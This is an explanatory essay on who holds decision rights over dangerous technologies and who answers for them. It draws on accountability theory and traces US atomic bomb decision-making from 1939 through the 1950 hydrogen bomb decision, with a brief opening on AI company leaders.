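# Who decides on powerful technologies: state programmes, companies and individuals from the atomic bomb to advanced AI

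## What it means to decide about a dangerous technology and to answer for it

Some technologies can kill or harm people on a larger scale than ordinary accidents. Nuclear weapons and reactors are the standard examples, but engineered microbes and deliberate interference with the climate also qualify, as does advanced artificial intelligence (AI), according to many of the people who build it. Deciding who may build each technology, who may release it, and to whom those people must answer is as much a political problem as a technical one. During the Second World War, governments made these decisions for the most dangerous technology of the day. Since then, much of the power to decide has passed to licensed firms, research groups, start-ups and, in AI, a handful of private companies.

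President Harry Truman decided in 1945 whether to use the atomic bomb, whereas company executives now decide whether to release an AI model. In a television interview in November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who had elected him and Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied (Fortune, 2025). He also said he was deeply uncomfortable that a few companies and a few people make such decisions (CBS News). Three months later he said on a podcast that power had gathered in AI companies "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026).

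A fair comparison of Truman and Amodei has to separate the power to decide from the duty to answer for the decision. The contrast between them is easy to overstate. Truman held public office, but he decided in secret, and voters could not judge a decision they did not know about. People can sue Amodei's company and customers can leave it, even though he faces no voters.

### Decision rights

A decision right is the effective power to start, fund, test, release, use or stop a technology, regardless of who holds that power on paper. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole call actual control over what happens "real authority" and distinguish it from formal authority, which is the right to decide. A minister who signs whatever the head of a laboratory puts in front of him has formal authority, while the head of the laboratory has real authority.

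These rights can be divided among many people and organisations, as with a new medicine. A chemist at a drug company starts the work, and the company's board funds it. A hospital ethics committee approves or refuses the first trial on patients. A regulator permits the sale, and doctors decide who takes the drug. If the drug turns out to damage the liver, the regulator can order it off the market, the company can withdraw it, and doctors can stop prescribing it. If one company did all this without a regulator or an ethics committee, its chief executive might hold every right except the right to use, which would stay with the doctors.

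*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) explains why private organisations split decisions up. It divides a decision into four steps: initiation (somebody proposes it), ratification (somebody chooses which proposals go ahead), implementation, and monitoring (somebody measures how the people in charge performed and rewards them accordingly). Trouble arises when managers do not bear much of the financial result of their decisions. Fama and Jensen argued that organisations that survive this problem let managers propose and carry out decisions but give approval and monitoring to other people, such as a board. This protects the "residual claimants", who take whatever gain or loss remains once the organisation has paid everyone else.

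The residual claimants in this theory accepted their risk by contract. A dangerous technology also puts at risk neighbours, patients or people in foreign cities who signed no contract and own no shares. A firm can therefore have a board that is exemplary for investors while the people in most danger have no part in any of the four steps.

Unlike the others, the right to stop can be lost. A regulator can recall a drug, but no one can take back a pathogen recipe once it is published or a bomb once it has exploded.

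### What it takes to be accountable

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and judge the conduct, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. This definition is narrower than common usage, which applies the word to almost any virtue of government, from openness to efficiency. It also gives observers criteria they can check.

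Bovens deliberately chose the word "consequences" over "sanctions". Ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone, yet they often obtain redress. Auditors usually expose waste and leave parliament to act on it. Publicity can be enough. He cites Edith Cresson, a European commissioner who lost her public standing and career through coverage of nepotism allegations against her. Consequences need only be possible, so a forum that approves of what it hears and punishes nobody has still held the actor to account.

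Accountability requires a body that can question a decision-maker and impose consequences for a bad answer. Publishing information is necessary for this but not sufficient, because nobody in particular has to examine what is published. Consulting the public before a decision is participation and giving orders is control, and neither amounts to accountability. A company that posts the results of its safety tests has been transparent, but it becomes accountable only when such a body can ask why it ran those tests and left out others.

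Bovens had European public bodies in mind, but writers on AI have adopted his scheme. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for software built on large language models, prefers it to looser definitions because its users must specify who an actor answers to, by what standards and with what consequences. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) adds that people who have been harmed, or their representatives, deserve a place in the forum.

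That claim takes a side in an older dispute over who may call the powerful to account. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, distinguish a delegation view, which gives this right to those who entrusted the powerful with their power, from a participation view, which gives it to those affected by their actions. Both views make an elected government accountable to its citizens, but only the participation view makes it accountable to foreigners, who have no vote but whom its weapons might kill. The views also differ on companies. Managers hold power that shareholders delegated to them, and Grant and Keohane see little reason to expect shareholders to object when the firm gains at outsiders' expense. Cooper's question to Amodei matters only to someone who thinks investors' consent is not enough.

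Timing is a harder problem, because accountability comes after the fact. Grant and Keohane illustrate this with the US constitution. They count impeachment as a mechanism of accountability because it is used to judge a decision already taken, but they exclude the president's veto because it prevents a decision. Bovens is less strict and counts a forum's veto among the possible consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* allows that a forum may watch while the actor is still at work, but it too treats accountability as basically retrospective. Judgement afterwards is poor protection against a technology whose first failure could kill thousands. Accountability can still do some good in advance, because people who expect to be questioned tend to take more care. That effect depends on their believing that somebody will be left in a position to question them.

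Splitting up decision rights also involves so many people in a policy that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. Bovens discusses this as the "problem of many hands". A forum can then hold responsible the whole organisation, the person at the top, every member, or each individual in proportion to their part. Bovens thinks the last approach is the fairest, but it requires the most inside knowledge, which outsiders to a weapons laboratory or a software company rarely have.

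### The channels, and what closes them

Accountability runs through several channels, and secrecy and private ownership do not close the same ones.

| Channel | What it can do | Effect of secrecy | Effect of private ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections and legislatures | Voters remove a government; legislators question officials and cut budgets | Closes elections; leaves at most the few legislators who know | Closes elections; leaves hearings and new laws |
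| Regulators | Inspect, fine, withdraw permission | Closes it unless inspectors have access | Leaves it open where a law covers the firm |
| Courts and liability | Order damages, punish crimes | Largely closes it: victims lack evidence, or do not know that they are victims | Leaves it open, often wider than against a state |
| Insurers | Ask about risks, set a price, refuse cover | Closes it: nobody can price an unknown risk | Opens it; states mostly carry their own risks |
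| Boards and investors | Dismiss managers, withhold money | Leaves the board; closes it to outside investors | Opens it, on behalf of the owners |
| Staff | Refuse, resign, report | Narrows it: disclosure may be a crime | Narrows it: the employer can dismiss them |
| Press | Damages reputations, alerts the other forums | Closes it until somebody leaks | Leaves it open, usually without a right to documents |

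The column on secrecy follows Grant and Keohane's point that every form of accountability needs information, but only those that work through markets, peers, reputation or democratic control of a government need it to be widely available. An official can give a full account to a superior in private, as can an agency to whoever funds it. A secret programme may therefore have strict internal accountability but almost none to outsiders.

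*The accountability of Community Sector Agencies* (Mulgan 2001) compares who answers to whom in government departments, listed companies and charities. All of them answer to the courts for obeying the law. On general policy, however, a department answers to the public, through parliament, auditors and freedom-of-information law, while a company answers to its shareholders. A member of the public who dislikes what a company does can buy elsewhere ("exit") but has no right to an explanation ("voice"). Exit is little help to someone who lives downwind of the company but was never its customer.

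Mulgan found charities the least accountable, with trustees who mostly answered only to each other. Mulgan studied Australian welfare organisations, so this may not hold for a research institute, but it is a reason not to assume that a non-profit developer answers to more people than a commercial one.

Staff are perhaps better described as a source of information for the other channels than as a forum themselves. Mulgan also found that private-sector whistle-blowers were likely to face dismissal and attempts to discredit them, while the public service officially tolerated exposing illegality and some jurisdictions protected it by law. That tolerance may not extend to secret work.

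Private companies can be easier to hold liable in court than states. Under sovereign immunity, people can sue a state only where it has agreed to be sued, and ordinary firms have no equivalent protection. Criminal law also tends to shield states more than firms. Bovens wrote in 2007 that Norway, Denmark and Ireland were the only European countries to accept the criminal liability of central as well as local government. But a company can pay damages only up to the value of its assets. If the harm it might cause exceeds that value, the threat of damages deters it much less, which is known as the judgment-proof problem.

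None of this shows that one sector is more accountable overall. Mulgan (2000), in *Comparing Accountability in the Public and Private Sectors*, found that companies were more accountable for their financial results, while public bodies faced stricter demands on process and general policy. According to an article in Governing, the sectors are likewise accountable in different ways, and neither is systematically more accountable. Grant and Keohane report that the One World Trust scored seven non-governmental organisations, six firms and five intergovernmental bodies on eight criteria and found no significant difference overall between the three groups. This is weak evidence about dangerous technology, since it covers only eighteen organisations and uses criteria such as complaint procedures and access to information, but it does count against guessing an organisation's accountability from its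 type.

A company can also be both privately owned and secretive. Voters cannot hold it to account because it is private, and the press, outside investors and insurers cannot because they do not know what it is doing. Its own board may then be the only body left that it answers to.

### Four questions

Four questions cover most of this, and they apply equally to a ministry, a company and a man in a garage:

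1. Who decided?
2. Who outside could find out?
3. Who outside could stop it?
4. Who paid for harm?

"Who decided" means who actually held each decision right. "Outside" means outside the chain of command, which includes the president who directs a state programme and a company's board, but not a legislature or a regulator. The second and third questions are about what people *could* do, because even an unused power to inspect or halt work may influence a developer. They need separate answers because a journalist may learn all about a project but be unable to stop it, while a committee with a veto may never hear of it.

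The last question is who ended up bearing the cost, whatever the law intended. This can be the developer, an insurer, taxpayers or the injured people themselves.

### What "responsible" means

Responsibility and accountability are different, though people often use the words interchangeably. A professional who acts on conscience is responsible, but Mulgan insists that she is accountable only if someone else can call on her to explain herself. He thinks that counting conscience as a form of accountability can even be self-serving, because it lets experts hide how little they answer to anyone. Responsibility is a matter of conduct, and four kinds of conduct matter for the developer of a dangerous technology.

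Precaution means acting before anyone has established the danger. Developers should be judged by what they knew or could have found out at the time, because the outcome also depends on luck. Candour means promptly telling the authorities and the people harmed, before a leak or a lawsuit forces the developer to. Stopping shows willingness only if the developer gives something up, so a company that cancels a project it can no longer afford has shown very little. Compensation should be judged by both the amount and how long the victims had to fight for it.

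A developer can do well on one of these and badly on another, for instance by paying generously for harm it made no effort to prevent. It also matters whether the developer had a choice. If a firm installs a safety system because an inspector would otherwise shut it down, the inspector deserves most of the credit. A claim that companies are more or less responsible than governments may be about their character or about the rules they work under, and evidence for one kind of claim is weak evidence for the other.

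### A scale with mixtures

The scale starts with the state programme, which a government funds, directs and owns, even where contractors do the work. The second type is the licensed firm, a private developer that may operate only with a public authority's permission and under its inspection. The third is the self-governing company, which sets its own limits and can change them without anyone's consent. The last is the lone individual, who does not need to persuade even a colleague. Public authority has fewer decision rights at each step, but accountability need not fall at the same rate. A licensed firm with inspectors on site may answer to more outsiders than a secret government laboratory.

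Most real cases mix forms of accountability, and the mixture can lack something that each form had on its own. Goodin, in *Democratic Accountability*, argues that states hold people to account for their actions, markets for their results and non-profit bodies for their intentions. These regimes can complement one another, but they can also undercut one another when someone applies the methods of one to the work of another. Mulgan, in *Government Accountability for Outsourced Services*, examined one such mixture, Australia's Job Network, in which private contractors delivered a public service. The government maintained that it remained fully accountable. Mulgan nevertheless confirmed an accountability deficit, and interpreted the government's claim mostly as a refusal to shift blame to the contractors, even where some channels of accountability had weakened.

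Sorting whole projects into "public" and "private" hides such losses of control. If a ministry pays for a project but only the contractor's engineers understand the test results, the contractor may in practice decide whether to stop it, even though the ministry has the formal right to do so.

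## 1939 to 1945: the atomic bomb as a secret state programme

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was an American state programme, although university physicists designed the bombs and private companies built and ran most of the plants. Some people now call for a "Manhattan Project for AI". Over six years, the power to decide passed in practice from a few refugee scientists to a committee of officials, then to one science administrator, then to the army, and finally to a president who had learned the project's purpose less than four months before the first bomb fell.

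### From a letter to the army

In December 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus. Each split releases energy and neutrons that can split further nuclei, so physicists soon suspected that a chain reaction might drive a bomb. Leo Szilard and Eugene Wigner, Hungarian physicists who had moved to the United States, feared that Germany would build one first. They drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed on 2 August 1939 and the economist Alexander Sachs delivered on 11 October.

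In Fama and Jensen's terms, the scientists could initiate decisions but not ratify them. Roosevelt gave the matter to a committee of three officials, who first approved $6,000 for uranium and graphite. Several other bodies followed.

| Body | Who sat on it | What it could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory Committee on Uranium (October 1939) | Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards; two ordnance officers, Keith Adamson and Gilbert Hoover | Advice to the president; small sums for experiments |
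| National Defense Research Committee (June 1940) | Vannevar Bush, president of the Carnegie Institution, in the chair; Briggs still ran its uranium committee, now made up of civilian scientists | Research contracts; who could take part and publish |
| Roosevelt's policy group (late 1941) | Roosevelt, Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, General George Marshall, Bush, and James Conant, president of Harvard | Whether to go on, and on what scale |
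| S-1 Executive Committee (June 1942) | Conant in the chair; Briggs, Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Eger Murphree, Harold Urey | Technical advice; supervision of research contracts |
| Military Policy Committee (September 1942) | Bush, with Conant as his alternate; General Wilhelm Styer; Admiral William Purnell | Oversight of General Leslie Groves, who ran the project |
| Interim Committee (May 1945) | Stimson, James Byrnes, Ralph Bard, William Clayton, Bush, Karl Compton, Conant, George Harrison | Advice on use, publicity and post-war law |

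Szilard never became a member of the committee that his letter had prompted. From June 1940, the new research committee barred foreign-born scientists from that committee for security reasons and banned publication of uranium and fission research.

Briggs moved slowly. In July 1941 a British committee, code-named MAUD, reported that a bomb was feasible in as little as two years. Briggs put the British papers in his safe without showing them to all the members of his committee. The Americans grasped their importance only after Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over in August to ask why nobody had responded. Nobody had given Briggs the authority to stop work on the bomb, but for a while his delays came close to doing so. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, describes the committee as badly run and under-funded, and says it held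 the programme back for three years.

Bush ended this by taking control of the work himself. In June 1941 Roosevelt made him director of a new Office of Scientific Research and Development, which answered personally to the president. Bush could authorise purchases himself, and the director of the Bureau of the Budget promised to cover any shortfall from funds the president controlled. On 9 October Bush briefed Roosevelt and Wallace. Roosevelt then restricted questions of policy to six people, of whom only he and Wallace had won an election.

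In June 1942 Roosevelt approved the army's takeover of the project, and in September Groves, an engineer officer, became director. Groves answered to the Military Policy Committee, so the project had internal accountability. But Bush and Conant, who understood the science best of those on the committee, had themselves pressed for the project.

### The companies and their terms

A bomb needed either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 is a rare form of uranium that is very costly to separate from the common form. Plutonium, then a newly discovered element, forms when uranium sits in a nuclear reactor. The army pursued both. Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide ran uranium separation plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, while the chemical company DuPont designed, built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State.

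DuPont had been reluctant to take part. A Senate inquiry in the 1930s had attacked it as a "merchant of death" for its profits from the First World War, and it did not want that name again. It agreed to work for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and gave up any claim to patents. The government chose the product, owned the plant and covered DuPont against losses and liability. The company therefore had little to gain from cutting corners, but it also would not have to pay if it was sued.

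DuPont's engineers still had authority over how to build the reactors. The physicists wanted 1,500 channels for fuel, and the engineers insisted on room for about 500 more as a margin for error. When the first large reactor started up in September 1944, a by-product of fission unexpectedly stopped the chain reaction, and the operators used the extra channels to overcome the problem. The contractor had correctly overruled its client's experts, though on whether the plant would work rather than on whom it might harm.

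Senior officials also consulted company heads. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* lists the presidents or senior executives of DuPont, Tennessee Eastman, Westinghouse and Union Carbide among those who met the Interim Committee on 1 June 1945. The committee wanted their view on how long the Soviet Union would need to build plants for making an atomic bomb, but they had no vote on the bomb.

### The money, and who in Congress knew

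According to Ord, the United States spent about $15 million in the programme's first three years and $1.8 billion in its last three. Digital History puts the total cost at $2 billion. Separating uranium took about 60 percent of the budget. Ord estimates that the programme employed nearly 140,000 people at its peak, or a thousandth of the American population.

Congress voted this money without debating it. The army put the sums under broad budget headings, such as engineering and speeding up production. In February 1944, when those headings could no longer hide the amounts, Stimson, Marshall and Bush briefed House Speaker Sam Rayburn and the two party leaders, John McCormack and Joseph Martin. The three congressmen agreed to get the money through without questions. A few senior senators received a similar briefing that June, and several members of the House Appropriations Committee visited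 Oak Ridge in 1945.

So the legislature kept its formal power to refuse the money, but the few members who knew about the programme had to rely on what its leaders told them. They could not consult an independent expert or explain their vote to the public.

Groves let most workers on the project know only what their own jobs required. The secrecy worked better against Americans than against the Soviet Union. Ord calls Soviet spying on the American and British programmes a dramatic success.

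### What Truman knew

Harry Truman became president on 12 April 1945, when Roosevelt died. As a senator he had led a committee that reviewed defence programmes, and according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation he first came across the Manhattan Project through that work. He had picked up hints of a very large secret undertaking, but in 1943 Stimson asked him to leave it alone, and he did. OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, therefore slightly overstates the case when it says he was unaware of the project before he took office.

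That exchange was probably the best chance anyone outside the programme had to question it. Truman led a congressional committee set up to examine military spending, but he accepted a minister's word and backed down. He learnt no more about the programme while he was vice president.

Stimson and Groves briefed Truman fully on 25 April 1945, with a history of the project and a timetable for testing the bomb and using it in combat. Stimson told him that within four months they would probably have "the most terrible weapon ever known in human history". By then the plants were running and the government had spent most of the money. Truman could have stopped the project only by overruling every adviser who understood it.

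### Would a test ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942 about eight physicists were discussing bomb design at Berkeley when Edward Teller asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen. If the explosion made it hot enough, nitrogen nuclei might fuse and release energy that made the surrounding air fuse too, spreading the reaction around the planet. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, took the question to his superior Arthur Compton, director of the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago.

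Hans Bethe, later head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos, made the first calculation. He told Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that he had found ignition "just incredibly unlikely". Teller then gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, whose more careful work satisfied Bethe before the first test, Trinity, on 16 July 1945.

Konopinski, Teller and a third physicist set out the argument in a 1946 report, LA-602. They compared how fast fusing nitrogen would produce energy at each temperature with how fast the hot air would lose it. Nuclei pass energy to electrons, which emit it as radiation, and the radiation escapes because air is so transparent to it. The physicists called the ratio of the rate of loss to the rate of production the safety factor. As long as it stays above 1, the reaction dies out.

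Where they were unsure of a number, they chose one that made ignition seem more likely, for example by exaggerating how readily nitrogen nuclei would fuse. Even so, the safety factor never fell below about 1.6, and was that low only at around a hundred billion degrees. Such a fire would also have to start in a large ball of air, about 57 metres in radius by one estimate, because fast particles would escape from a smaller one and carry the energy off. Heating that much air would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres. At that size, hot electrons would also lose energy to light, which would help to put the fire out.

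They concluded that a self-sustaining reaction was unlikely at any temperature (quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*). They also asked for more work, because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental data.

The story that Compton accepted a specific chance of destroying the world comes from a magazine interview. According to Horgan, the novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton approved the test after calculating odds of slightly less than one in three million. PJ Media (2025) says instead that he wanted the chance to be below three in a million, a limit nine times as high. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, these odds imply roughly 800 and 7,000 expected deaths.

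Compton probably never set such a limit. Bethe later wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been "no chance whatever" of ignition. He also told Horgan that Compton had not seen the calculations. But Bethe was defending his own work, and he had once been more cautious in public. Time reported that he told a Senate committee ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". Teller's recollections, recorded by Web of Stories, support Buck in one respect, that Compton took the danger seriously enough to use it as a main argument for setting up a separate laboratory.

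On this evidence, the physicists did not recklessly endanger the planet. They raised the question early, used assumptions that overstated the danger, and reached an answer that has held up. But everyone who checked the answer worked for the project, and nobody asked for an outside review. There was a precedent for one. In 1941 Bush had asked the National Academy of Sciences to review whether the uranium work was worth pursuing, although he got Compton as the review's chairman. The public could discuss the danger only after the war, when Bethe (1946) responded to public worries in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

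### The decision to use the bomb without warning

It is unclear whether the Interim Committee was meant to advise on using the bomb. OSTI's *Debate over How to Use the Bomb* includes the proper wartime use of atomic weapons in the committee's task. The official wording that the Atomic Heritage Foundation quotes covers wartime controls, publicity, and post-war research and law, but does not mention dropping the bomb. Groves had already set up a separate Target Committee. Atomic Archive's *Summary of Target Committee Meetings* (1945) lists four officers and eight scientists at that committee's meeting in Oppenheimer's office on 10 May.

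The Interim Committee nonetheless took up the question on 31 May and 1 June. Its members agreed on Byrnes's recommendation to use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, against "a war plant surrounded by workers' homes". They thought the shock of a new kind of weapon might persuade Japan's leaders to surrender and spare the soldiers who would otherwise have to invade. According to Atomic Archive, they opposed a warning because the bomb might be a dud, the Japanese might move prisoners of war into the target area, and the shock would be lost. Byrnes, the president's personal representative, went straight from the meeting to tell Truman, who reportedly agreed.

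A committee of scientists in Chicago was reaching a different conclusion. Compton had appointed its seven members, led by the physicist James Franck, to consider the bomb's political consequences. Their report, written largely by Eugene Rabinowitch, started from the premise that the United States could not keep its discoveries secret for long. Other countries would build bombs, and an arms race would follow unless governments agreed on international control. A surprise attack would damage the trust that any agreement depended on. The committee therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations, or keeping its existence secret for as long as possible.

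Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. It went to the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel, made up of Compton, Oppenheimer, Lawrence and Enrico Fermi. On 16 June they replied that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". But they wanted the government to tell Britain, Russia, France and China about the weapon beforehand, according to Atomic Archive's *Science Panel’s Report to the Interim Committee* (1945). They also said they had no special competence in political and military matters. On 21 June the Interim Committee sided with the panel on using the bomb, and the Franck Report went no further.

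The panel had a reasonable point about the demonstration, since nobody could be sure Japan's leaders would believe what they saw. But Franck's main argument was about the world after the war, and the panel answered it mostly with a judgement on how to end the war quickly. All four panel members also held senior posts in the project. One member of the Interim Committee, Bard, the under-secretary of the navy, changed his mind and wrote to Stimson to urge that the United States warn Japan before using the bomb.

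After meeting Byrnes without success in the spring, Szilard tried to reach President Truman directly with a petition, which 70 project scientists signed in July. They wrote that the project had begun as a defence against a German bomb and that this danger had passed. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer told Teller that scientists would do better to stay out of the matter, and Teller collected no signatures there.

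The signers were a small part of the staff, but their unease was common in Chicago. Farrington Daniels, who by then ran the laboratory there, polled 150 scientists:

- 15 percent wanted the military to use the bomb in whatever way would bring surrender at the least cost in Allied lives;
- 46 percent wanted a military demonstration in Japan, then a chance to surrender before full use;
- 26 percent preferred a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers;
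- 11 percent wanted only a public demonstration;
- 2 percent wanted no use in combat, and continued secrecy.

Some of the 46 percent may have had an attack on a real target in mind, so the poll does not show a clear majority against bombing a city.

Compton passed the petition to the army, and it reached Groves in late July. He held it until 1 August and then sent it to Stimson's office. Truman never saw it, because officials there saw no point in forwarding it to the White House when he was abroad and the proper authorities had already settled the question. Groves, meanwhile, had been looking for evidence to charge Szilard under the Espionage Act.

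Truman's part in the decision is less clear. In a later note held by the Truman Library, he recalled suggesting on 18 June that Japan have a chance to surrender after the test, and wrote that "that plan was followed". The Allies called on Japan to surrender on 26 July, under threat of "prompt and utter destruction", but did not mention the new weapon. The historian Alex Wellerstein doubts that anyone had briefed Truman in detail on how the military would use it. He told Will Thomas that he came to this view through Truman's July journal. The journal describes the target as "a purely military one", although the Interim Committee had recommended a plant surrounded by homes and Hiroshima was a city.

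The army's acting chief of staff signed the order of 25 July, which Groves had drafted and Stimson and Marshall had approved. It told the air force to drop the first bomb after about 3 August and further bombs as soon as they were ready, so the second bomb fell on Nagasaki on 9 August without a new decision by Truman. Truman had largely not interfered until then, but the next day he ruled that no third bomb could be dropped without his express authority.

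### The four questions

An elected government decided to build and use the bomb. Roosevelt started the programme, Truman succeeded him as the constitution provides, and a civilian secretary of war stood between the president and the generals. But almost nobody could question their decisions. Voters re-elected Roosevelt in November 1944 without knowing that the bomb existed, and Truman, whom they elected vice president, did not know either. Truman therefore had far more constitutional authority than public accountability. Once Americans could judge the result, more than three quarters approved in a survey of December 1945, and Truman won the election of 1948. This later approval is weak evidence of accountability, because it came from people whom the bombs had not hit.

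About a dozen legislators could learn something about the programme. Soviet intelligence learned a great deal about it. William Laurence, a journalist at the *New York Times*, had inside access, but he was drafting the government's announcements.

Congress could formally have stopped the project by refusing to fund it, but the effective vetoes came from within the chain of command. Secretary of War Henry Stimson removed Kyoto, the old capital, from the target list because he thought the city worth sparing, and his decision spared its people from the bomb.

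The people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki bore the harm from the two bombs, which by one estimate killed 200,000 civilians. The United States paid the survivors no compensation, and Japan gave up its citizens' war claims in the peace treaty of 1951. Japanese taxpayers began to fund the survivors' medical care in 1957.

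## 1946 to 1992: peacetime state programmes, their law, secrecy and harm

The army kept running the Manhattan Project for more than a year after the war, while politicians argued over who should control it in peacetime. The War Department drafted a bill that gave the military a strong role in controlling atomic energy, and the Truman administration at first supported it. Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, sponsored a civilian alternative. According to Atomic Archive, Groves objected that McMahon's bill took the weapons themselves out of military hands. Congress passed it anyway, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

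### What the Act of 1946 set up

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave control of the whole field to a new Atomic Energy Commission. The president appointed its five members with the Senate's consent and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission became the sole owner of all fissionable material, whoever had produced it, and of every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. Private companies could still run the plants under contract, as DuPont had during the war, but nobody could lawfully build an atomic weapon without the commission's authority.

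The president made the most important decisions. The commission could make bombs only with his express consent, which he had to renew at least once a year, and he set the yearly output of fissionable material. Nine civilians advised the commission on science. Officers on a Military Liaison Committee had a right to know about all military work, and could take a dispute to the president through the secretaries of war and the navy. According to the online history *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, civilians held almost the entire stockpile under Truman and the military took over most of it from Eisenhower onwards, but the authority to use a weapon remained with the president.

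This was an improvement on wartime. A published law now governed the programme, its heads needed Senate confirmation, and Congress had a formal right to information. But two features of the Act worked against outsiders.

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 defined "restricted data" as all data on making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power, unless the Atomic Energy Commission chose to release them. A physicist's new idea could therefore be secret before any official had seen it. Someone who disclosed such data with intent to injure the United States could be executed, and someone who only had reason to believe that the disclosure would injure it could be imprisoned for ten years.

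The commission also policed itself. It had to produce bombs, encourage other uses of atomic energy and protect people from both. The Act required its research contracts to include provisions to protect health and limit danger, but only such provisions "as the Commission may determine". No separate body set the standard or inspected the commission's own plants, and Congress did not split promotion from regulation until 1974.

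### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The same Act created a congressional committee of nine senators and nine representatives to oversee the commission. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* describes it as one of the most powerful committees in congressional history. Every bill on atomic energy went to it. The law required the commission to keep it "fully and currently informed", and in 1954 Congress extended that duty to the Defense Department. The committee employed about 20 staff, while the law limited most committees to ten. From 1951 the commission also had to submit certain plans to the committee and wait before acting, so that the committee had time to block them. For example, it had to wait 30 days before sharing restricted data with another country.

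In 1944 a few congressional leaders had taken the army's word for how it was spending the money. The Joint Committee could demand papers before a decision was made and hire people who understood them. But the rest of Congress learned little more than before. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without knowing how many atomic weapons the military had or where they were. He found out after he joined the Joint Committee in 1971.

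The committee's members also shared the goal of expanding nuclear technology. Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, who studied the committee in 1961, judged that the country would almost certainly have spent much less on atomic energy under ordinary committees. Craig Hosmer, a committee member, complained in 1960 that nobody was sure which policies the committee decided and which the commission decided. In Bovens's terms, the committee was a forum that had become a second actor, and it was badly placed to judge decisions it had helped to make. By 1976 the campaign group Common Cause was calling it a "huckster" for the nuclear industry. Congress abolished the committee the next year.

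### The hydrogen bomb

The hardest decision under this arrangement came after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. Edward Teller and others wanted an all-out effort to build the "Super", which would use an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium is cheap, and adding more of it makes a larger explosion, so the only limit on the weapon's size was the difficulty of delivering it.

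The commission consulted its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer. The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave the Super a better than even chance of working within five years, and all eight members present opposed an all-out effort. They expected the bomb to devastate hundreds of square miles, so using it would mean slaughtering civilians. Six of them, including Conant, wanted an unconditional promise never to build it. Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the president to invite other countries to make the same pledge. They argued that the United States could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge, even without inspectors. All eight asked the government to declassify enough information for a public statement.

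Lilienthal (1949), the commission's chairman, reported the five commissioners' views to Truman in the memorandum *Development of a “Super” Bomb*. Three opposed the weapon, and two wanted to approach Moscow in secret first and go ahead if that failed. All five thought public discussion necessary and desirable. One of the three opponents, the physicist Henry Smyth, pointed out that Truman could reverse a refusal more easily than a decision to go full speed ahead.

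The memorandum also warned that the Joint Committee was preparing to act. The committee's members had better access to the programme than any other outsiders. Some had toured the laboratories and come back enthusiastic, and McMahon, the chairman, was pressing for a crash programme.

Truman referred the question to a special committee of Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and Lilienthal (*The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). He complained of "being blitzed" by the military (*The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*, History Today), but seems to have had little doubt about the outcome. On 31 January 1950 he announced that he had directed the commission to continue work on all atomic weapons, including "the so-called hydrogen or superbomb" (*Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). In a letter to Lilienthal the same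 day, he forbade the release of any further official information without his approval, according to an archive's summary (*Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*, 2023).

The letter told the commission to find out whether the weapon was technically feasible. It also ordered work on the necessary ordnance and means of delivery to go ahead at the same time, as Foster, the acting secretary of defense, recalled in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*. The National Security Council's *NSC 68* quotes advice to Truman in which officials wondered whether a programme to establish feasibility would prejudge the larger decisions. The scientists had in effect answered that question in October, when they reported that only building and exploding a design could establish whether it worked.

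Herbert York, a physicist who had directed a weapons laboratory, later argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the overruled advisers had been basically correct. Their forecast looks poor, however. The majority thought it by no means certain that the Soviet Union would have a hydrogen bomb within a decade, but the Soviets tested a partly thermonuclear device in 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in 1955. Yet the majority had also argued that the United States could respond to a Soviet hydrogen bomb with its existing atomic stockpile, and that argument did not depend on when the Soviets built one.

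Truman was more accountable for this decision than for the one in 1945, because voters learned of it on the day he announced it. But they could not weigh the case against it, because the government kept most of the advisers' report secret until 1974.

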